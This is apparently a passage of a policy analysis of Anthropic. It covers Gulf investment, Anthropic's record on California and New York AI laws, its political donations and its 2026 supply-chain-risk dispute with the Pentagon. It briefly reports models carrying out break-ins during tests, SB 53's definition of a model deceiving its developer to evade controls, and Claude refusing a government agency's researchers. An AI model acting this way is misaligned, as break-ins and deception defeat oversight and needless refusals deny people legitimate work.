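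MGX probably couldn't have made most of its gain on the shares it bought in 2026. Suppose it put $900 million into the February round, the most that "several hundred million" could mean. Anthropic's valuation rose at most 4.6-fold between then and the listing, from $380 billion to $1.75 trillion, so those shares would have gained about $3.2 billion. To make the other $16.8 billion on shares bought in May, MGX would have needed to invest over $20 billion, nearly a third of that whole round. It plans to spend only about $10 billion a year in total, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

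MGX therefore either invested much more in February than Bloomberg expected or made most of its profit on shares it already owned. Those could include the FTX shares, since Mubadala is one of MGX's founding partners, but this is a guess. If so, most of Abu Dhabi's profit comes from a purchase that brought Anthropic no money and came 16 months before Amodei's message. That would weaken the charge that his decision in 2025 enriched a dictatorship by $20 billion. It would also mean that the Gulf investor that profited most from Anthropic had paid the company fairly little.

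Qatar's profit is harder to estimate because QIA hasn't published the size of its stake. Each $100 million it invested in September 2025 could have grown to as much as $950 million by the listing, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in between.

### Did Anthropic need the money?

When Amodei wrote his message, $100 billion was more than Anthropic was worth. Its last funding round, in early 2025, had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of just over $60 billion, according to Singh in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. OpenAI was worth five times as much and already had Gulf backers. This would have worried an executive who believed computing power decides who leads.

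Raising money then became much easier. Anthropic sought $10 billion in the round that closed in February 2026, and so many investors wanted to join that it took $30 billion. It could almost certainly have filled that round without MGX and QIA. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures that thezvi quotes.

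The known Gulf contributions are small beside that total. Even $900 million from MGX would be 3 per cent of the February round and well under 1 per cent of all the capital raised. GIC is the best-documented sovereign investor. It has put in more than $4.5 billion, or about 3 per cent of the total, and owns about 1 per cent of the company, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC*.

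Anthropic could reply that its cash in the bank is not spare, because its spending commitments are several times as large. It also could not have known in 2025 how popular it would become. Both points are fair, but the second applies only to its first decision to take Gulf money. By February 2026 other investors were lining up, and the company still took Gulf money in that round and the next.

### Where the line between money and control holds

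A data centre on Gulf soil gives the local government physical power over it. Officials could cut the electricity, seize the chips or try to copy the weights of any model running there. Owning shares in Anthropic doesn't let them do any of this. The distinction Amodei drew is therefore real, and Anthropic's rivals have pursued data centres in the Gulf. OpenAI has a project in Abu Dhabi. Semafor's *Saudi's HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, made the investment after plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom and for the use of xAI's Grok chatbot there. No similar arrangement between Anthropic and its Gulf investors has come to light.

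A "passive" investor can still have votes. The shares that MGX bought in the public offering carry one vote each, like everyone else's. Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same time, but those went to seven technology companies, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO*. MGX's votes can't outweigh the founders', though, and no Gulf fund is known to have a board seat. Investors in private rounds sometimes negotiate further rights, such as access to financial information, but these usually lapse when a company goes public. The Gulf funds that invested in Anthropic don't appear to have had any such rights that other investors lacked.

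### Influence without votes

Amodei saw a weakness in his own distinction. He told staff that the implied promise of money in future rounds could give the investors some soft power and make it harder for Anthropic to refuse them later. He also worried that the largest sums might not be available without concessions. If Anthropic's managers knew that further investment depended on good relations, they might offer a government a data centre, an early look at a new model or less criticism without being asked.

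A purely financial relationship with a sovereign investor can grow. GIC, Singapore's fund and the other sovereign investor in Anthropic, first bought shares in 2025, and about a year later, by August 2026, it had become a partner in building data centres for the company. There is nothing sinister about this, and Singapore was not among the governments Amodei was worried about, but a Gulf fund could propose the same arrangement.

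MGX has more reason than most investors to have political aims, because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In October he led a board meeting that reviewed the Anthropic investment and discussed selling some of MGX's holdings to return money to its investors, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026). MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so it could respond to a refusal from Anthropic by investing its next billions in a rival.

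Still, repeated funding creates dependence only if the company would struggle to replace the funder. QIA has invested in three rounds running and MGX in two, followed by the share sale, but more than 300 investors have backed Anthropic. MGX's whole planned budget for a year would cover about a seventh of the $71 billion that Anthropic owes suppliers in the year to September 2027. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it can raise money from almost anyone. MGX could try to punish Anthropic by selling off its shares, but that would lower the value of MGX's own stake.

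Gulf investors' influence would show up first in what Anthropic says and builds. If Anthropic stopped objecting to exports of advanced chips to the Gulf, or announced a large data centre there, Amodei's line would have failed. A softer tone in private would be much harder to detect.

### Democracies, dictators and Chinese customers

In October 2024, nine months before the message, Amodei published an essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, arguing that democracies "need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. He gave two reasons: to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them, and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. Selling a small stake to Abu Dhabi is compatible with the first, because it leaves the technology under American control. It is harder to reconcile with the second, because the profits enrich rulers who can spend the money as they like.

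Anthropic took a much harder line on China. In September 2025, the same week it announced Qatar's investment, it stopped selling Claude to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it doesn't serve, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese group can't get around it through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can force companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services. Amodei later said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, about as much as Bloomberg expected MGX to invest in February.

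Barring Chinese-owned customers while accepting Gulf investment is consistent if the aim is to limit who controls or can use powerful AI. A Chinese-owned customer would be able to use Claude, while a Gulf fund with a small stake gets a share of the profits. Anthropic's ownership test draws a similar line, since it applies to controlling stakes and not to small holdings. But the two policies conflict if the aim is to avoid strengthening authoritarian governments, because money strengthens them too.

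Critics say Anthropic kept its principles only until they meant giving up money. It turned away Saudi money that would have gone to FTX's creditors, but later welcomed investment in Anthropic itself from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Futurism calls this "a major reversal" and says Amodei let the prospect of cash override his conscience. The excuse that rivals had already sought Gulf money could justify almost anything. It is also awkward from a company that says it pulls the industry towards higher standards, because Anthropic was copying a practice it disliked. Anthropic explained its reasoning only to its staff, and the public learned of it from a leak.

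Defenders would say that it isn't hypocritical to support a rule for everyone but decline to follow it alone after it fails. A person can campaign for higher taxes without voluntarily paying more. Anthropic refused the deals it considered most dangerous while its rivals signed them, and its ban on Chinese-controlled customers shows that it will give up revenue when it thinks control is at stake. Amodei was also franker about the downsides in his message than executives usually are, even if he wrote it for colleagues. And if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer, turning down capital also sacrifices some safety.

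That last argument depends on the claim that Anthropic needed this particular money, which was hard to believe by 2026. The defenders have a stronger case on control, and the public record so far supports it. Anthropic could strengthen that case by publishing how much each sovereign fund has invested and on what terms, and by promising to disclose any request from a fund that goes beyond a return on its shares.

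## Which AI laws has it supported and opposed?

Anthropic has supported laws that make AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2024 it resisted a bill that would have let the state judge those plans and punish developers for bad ones before anyone was hurt. Its critics accuse it of bending regulation to its own advantage. Some think it wants heavy rules that would crush smaller competitors, and others think it wants rules too light to constrain it. California's 2025 AI law, which Anthropic endorsed, better supports the second view.

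### The first California bill

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to set up safety programmes before training, then assess each finished model and submit to outside audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A new Frontier Model Division would have overseen this.

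In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written. It shared the bill's aims and thought companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on their own. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate safety plan even if its models had hurt nobody.

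Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to set such standards. Its own leaders had worked on the RSP for months, and the first time they applied it to a product they found many ambiguities. A new agency that had never built a frontier model might order the wrong precautions, or use its vague powers for political ends. The company proposed a different approach, which it called deterrence:

1. A developer that spends more than $100 million on training a model must publish a safety plan, but the state doesn't control what is in it.
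2. Before any harm occurs, the state can act against a developer that has no plan, doesn't follow its plan or lies about it. It can also act if a catastrophe is imminent.
3. If a catastrophe does happen and a poor plan contributed to it, the developer shares the liability, even if someone else misused the model.

If a developer had never tested whether its model could help make biological weapons, California could probably have sued over the missing tests immediately under the original bill. Under Anthropic's version, the state would have had to wait unless the danger was imminent, but after an attack the missing tests would have counted against the developer in court.

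The third step would have been a real burden on AI companies. In Anthropic's view, developers have a duty to look for catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable steps to prevent them. Anthropic conceded that courts would not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist planned an attack on one of its laptops, but AI developers, unlike laptop makers, can in principle train their product to refuse to help.

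Deterrence works poorly against the disasters Anthropic's founders fear most. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it expects to survive the disaster and be able to pay. An engineered pandemic could cost far more than any AI start-up is worth, and if AI killed everyone, no one would be left to file a lawsuit. Anthropic's better argument was that bad rules don't prevent disasters either, and that in 2024 the state would probably have written bad ones.

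### What Anthropic got

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the amended bill and with SB 53, the law California passed a year later. The middle column draws on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, who worked for an advocacy group that supported the bill, and on Anthropic's account of what had not changed.

| Issue | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as amended | SB 53 as enacted |
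|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties before harm | Only for having no plan, ignoring it or lying about it, or for imminent catastrophe | Only for imminent risks or threats to public safety | For not publishing or following a plan, false statements and unreported incidents |
| New regulator | None | None, but an existing agency takes over its main duties | None |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Depends partly on the quality of the plan | As requested | No such rule |
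| Identity checks on big cloud customers | Remove | Kept | None |
| Uniform prices for computing power and models | Remove | Removed | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days instead of 72 hours | Not extended | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Developers' own employees only | Contractors still covered, with lighter duties | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
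| Full version of a redacted plan | Developer keeps a copy for five years | Attorney general can demand it | Developer keeps the removed material for five years |

Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reports that, at Anthropic's suggestion, the bill dropped the attorney general's power to sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reports that some people in the industry thought the amendments undermined the bill. Wiener said he had not accepted everything the company wanted, while calling Anthropic "a world leader on both innovation and safety".

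Anthropic's request to drop the identity checks has drawn particular suspicion because its large investors Amazon and Google sell cloud computing. Anthropic said the checks duplicated federal requirements. It would have made the same request whether it wanted to avoid duplication or help its investors.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Gavin Newsom a final letter, signed by Amodei. He described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had wanted. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was not certain. He still worried that the attorney general could ask a court for orders against a developer before any harm occurred, and that the rules for auditors were ambiguous.

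The letter stopped short of endorsing the bill. Anthropic had promised its support only if the legislature made every change it asked for, so it could get the largest changes and still decline to endorse the bill. It was still friendlier to the bill than its main rivals were. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with objections, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to a Reuters report on ThePrint. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could also be dangerous.

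Nobody can tell whether a more supportive letter would have changed the governor's mind, but the AI company most worried about catastrophe gave him only cautious reasons to sign.

### How SB 53 turned company practice into law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Newsom signed the bill three weeks later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

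SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use and how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic already had a similar document, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Large developers must also publish a report with each new model summarising its risks. Anthropic already did this in its system cards, and the law lets developers use a system card to meet the requirement. Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed.

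Besides publishing a safety framework, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to the person who raised them. They may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they can be fined if they don't follow their published framework.

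The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines critical incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and makes catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty under this law to report the break-ins its models carried out during tests in 2026.

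The bill was stronger in July 2025, when it included yearly independent audits from 2030 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The committee's September analysis lists the concessions Wiener then made to opponents (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation, raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

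Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the last of these amendments. There is no evidence that it asked for them in 2025, and the industry groups that still opposed the bill are more likely to have asked. But Anthropic praised the amended bill for putting "trust but verify" into practice, which was a generous description because the bill had just lost its audit requirement. Developers must now describe how they use outside assessors, but no outsider has to check whether a framework works.

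Anthropic did ask that developers give more detail about their tests, that regulators have the power to update the rules, and that lawmakers bear in mind that a threshold based on computing power could miss some dangerous models. It did not ask for the audits to be restored, and it didn't mention liability for catastrophes, which it had called the core of its own proposal a year earlier. In the August 2024 letter, Amodei had warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 adds a fine for companies that break their own plans, but it does nothing about companies that publish weak plans and follow them.

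Such a rule can even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. Anthropic avoided this problem by writing a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeping the RSP, which still contained the pledge to pause, as a voluntary policy. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply.

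When Anthropic published the framework that December, it said SB 53 would stop developers from "quietly" abandoning their commitments when competition intensified. Two months later, it openly gave up the pause pledge, citing competition. The law did not prevent this. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

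### New York, and a ban on state laws

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of policy, criticised it as too broad and said that its fines threatened smaller companies. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, so the claim about smaller companies was hard to defend, and safety advocates accused him of misleading people. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act with changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and Anthropic welcomed it. It takes effect in January 2027.

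Anthropic would prefer one federal law to a different law in each state, but it does not want Congress to override state laws without replacing them. In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The federal law that Anthropic proposed in 2025 closely resembles SB 53. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, and bar them from lying about whether they followed their frameworks or punishing employees who raised concerns. Preempting state laws on those terms would put little burden on Anthropic, but it could stop states from requiring audits or creating liability. How good this trade-off would be for the public depends on how much the federal law adds to what California already requires.

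### Chip export controls

Anthropic has been less cautious in supporting export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips to foreign countries. In January 2025 Amodei argued that strict controls could keep China from matching American AI. That April Anthropic backed a Biden administration rule that limited chip exports country by country, and suggested ways to tighten it. The Trump administration dropped the rule the next month. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

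Anthropic's support for export controls is the part of its record that best fits the idea of raising rivals' costs. SB 53 places roughly the same requirements on Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to compete at all and may leave more chips for American buyers. But OpenAI and Google would gain just as much, and the policy also follows from Amodei's long-held view that democracies should lead in AI. It also has a downside for Anthropic, because it annoys Nvidia, which makes some of the chips Anthropic depends on.

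### Money for the 2026 elections

On 12 February, Anthropic announced its first large political gift, $20 million to Public First Action (*Anthropic is donating $20 million to Public First Action*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) describes the group as bipartisan, with ties to two super PACs, one for each party. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Public First Action wants the public to know more about AI companies, supports chip export controls, and opposes federal preemption of state AI laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them.

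Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched by executives at OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic donates USD20m to US political group backing AI regulation*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that the network planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation.

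The two sides first clashed over a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on advertisements and messages against Alex Bores by the time Public First Action's Democratic arm put $450,000 behind him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which Clark had criticised eight months before the Anthropic-funded group backed him.

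Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July, bringing its total to $40 million, probably somewhat under 40 per cent of everything the group had raised by then.

When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that both were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence the election of any candidate. This restriction has a limited effect, because a group that receives $40 million for education can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Anthropic didn't pay for the advertisements supporting Bores, but its money probably made them easier to afford.

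### Two opposite accusations

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company or industry gets rules written for its own benefit instead of the public's. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks's claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

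Lee (2025) writes in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the post was prompted by an essay in which Clark described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. The Decoder reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025) writes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei rejected the charge a week later and that Reid Hoffman, the investor and LinkedIn co-founder, also defended the company.

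People who worry about catastrophic risk accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to weaken strong bills, then endorsing the weak ones that survive. The MisAnthropic Statement includes a version of this charge. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for a law that would require safety plans but let companies decide what went into them, so some of these critics go too far when they claim it opposed mandatory plans.

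### Does SB 53 hurt start-ups?

If Sacks is right, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, should be expensive for small companies. The law divides developers by the computing power they use to train a model and by their previous year's revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

| Developer | Duties under SB 53 | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations | None | None |
| A model above 10^26 operations, revenue of $500 million or less | A short report with each new model, incident reports, no misleading claims about catastrophic risk, protection for whistleblowers | None |
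| A model above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million | All of these, plus a safety framework, risk summaries and an anonymous channel for employees | Up to $1 million per violation |

A start-up that builds an app on top of Claude has no obligations under the law. If it trains its own frontier model, it has to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The fines don't apply to it, but its employees could sue if it punished them for reporting a danger. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to write a framework.

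A company just above that revenue threshold has a slight but real disadvantage compared with Anthropic. If the paperwork cost $5 million a year, for instance, that would be 1 per cent of the company's revenue, but less than 0.02 per cent of what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. Very few companies are in that position. Start-ups are also Anthropic's customers, so it would have little to gain from ruining them.

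Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's part in the "frenzy". Anthropic declined to endorse SB 1047, criticised the RAISE Act, and backed SB 53 only after the state Senate had passed it 37–0. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53. Several business associations opposed at least the version they had seen, which would be odd if established technology companies saw the bill as protection from competitors.

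A better version of his argument is that SB 53 might be only a first step. The legislature wrote into it that smaller companies' models could become dangerous and might need further laws. If dozens of states passed their own versions with different thresholds, the laws together could burden start-ups that no single one was meant to affect. Frightening essays by Anthropic's founders might make this more likely. But this is a prediction about future laws, and Anthropic's preference for a single federal standard would make it less likely to come true.

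### Does it ask anything new of Anthropic?

If the safety advocates' charge is right, Anthropic should favor rules that it already meets and could easily afford to break, and SB 53 comes close to this. The largest fine for a single violation is about what Anthropic earned every 12 minutes in 2026. The final law also resembles the company's July 2024 letter in several details, including the 15-day deadline, the five-year rule and the absence of a new regulator. Anthropic had also asked California to exclude American military and intelligence operations from its definition of harm, a request unrelated to start-ups, and SB 53 goes further by excluding risks from any lawful federal activity.

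This doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote the law to suit itself. The expert group's report supported a similar approach, other companies wanted many of the same changes, and a light bill was more likely to become law after an earlier one had been vetoed. A company sincere about safety would also want the law to hold rivals to its own good practices, because they could otherwise save money by doing less. On this evidence, Anthropic would have endorsed the same bill whether it cared about safety or about its costs.

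Anthropic's support for a law is better evidence of its commitment to safety when the law would be expensive for the company. Its 2024 proposal on liability partly meets that test, since a frontier developer would have had a great deal to lose. The proposal counts in Anthropic's favour, but the company offered it in exchange for removing enforcement it disliked, and stopped pressing for it when SB 53 was introduced without it.

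Anthropic has since changed its position on the power it resisted most. Amodei wrote in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once developers had established what worked. During the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, the company endorsed a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was fair. The suspension gave it an obvious interest in a fair process, but such a law would still let officials stop Anthropic from selling Claude before the model had caused any harm. If the company spends money and political favour on getting such a law passed, the charge that it only supports rules it already meets will be much harder to sustain.

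## How has the US federal government treated it?

So far, the US government has treated Anthropic more harshly than its rivals. It used Claude for some of its most sensitive work, then in March 2026 declared Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. Federal courts have since disagreed about whether the sanctions were lawful, and other parts of the government have kept seeking access to Anthropic's newest models.

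### Cooperation before 2026

Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, were both early to government testing of their models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced agreements with both companies on the same day, giving it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it kept working with both companies. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, that Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models with the industry.

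Anthropic has a better claim to a head start in classified work. It said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. Judge Rita Lin writes in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025.

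In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The next month Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government under a deal with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms for using Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic relied on the contract to enforce these bans, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

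In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

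Better models could remove the first objection, so Amodei could drop it without changing his principles. The second would probably grow stronger, because a more capable model can piece together more information about more people. A promise to stay within the law would also do little to reassure someone who thinks the law is out of date.

The Pentagon reasonably wanted one rule for every supplier, since commanders need to know in advance what their software will do. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI service contracts. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If his account is accurate, this is the best evidence for the complaint that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. But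 Anthropic was offering to allow exceptions to a ban that would otherwise have had none.

The dispute grew worse after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive overseas operation, which media reports identified as Maduro's capture. Lin's order gives a milder account. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software supplier. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

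### The ultimatum and the sanctions

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats conflicted, since the first made sense only if Claude was too dangerous to use and the second only if the military couldn't do without it.

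Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Over the next week, the government took three steps:

- Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs".
- Hegseth told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even when it had nothing to do with defence.
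- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies quickly began cutting off Claude. But on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, but not from Anthropic. The Pentagon treated these rivals better, but their positions were not quite comparable because, by Hegseth's account, no other supplier had raised Anthropic's objections.

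### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a technology and affect how it works |
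| Does motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in work for the department |

In California, Lin found that the Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic had the access to do this. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is on Pentagon systems, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before using it.

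The remaining question was trust. Michael had written that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had not given it a fair hearing first. She also ruled that Hegseth had no power to order the boycott. She had suspended the sanctions in March and now blocked them permanently, but she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

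The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit interpreted the other law more broadly. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found that training Claude to refuse some tasks was enough to count as manipulation. They did not question Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode.

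As evidence, the majority cited a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin's order describes what appears to be the same episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also noted that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

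Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee like the other two judges, dissented. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

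The majority's reasoning could reach well beyond Anthropic, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, calls the decision "troubling." Defenders can reply that the refusals mattered because Anthropic and the Pentagon were still disputing what Claude should do. That reading makes the ruling narrower, but it also suggests that a company can protect itself by accepting the Pentagon's terms. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued similarly in its request for a rehearing, saying the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

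On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's own ban remains in force unless the court steps in, but civilian agencies may use Claude.

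### What the sanctions cost

The Pentagon contract was worth little to Anthropic. Spread over two years, $200 million is $100 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of the company's annualized revenue in February 2026.

Its other customers mattered much more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that over 100 businesses contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the sanctions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients under the full sanctions, which it expected to cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

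Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. The government's lawyers argued that the company's rising valuation showed it hadn't suffered much. Lin replied that her order had been blocking the sanctions. But the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation, so the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic while the company grew quickly.

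The wider boycott could have been far more damaging. Anthropic depends on large technology companies for computing power, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped those three from selling computing power to Anthropic.

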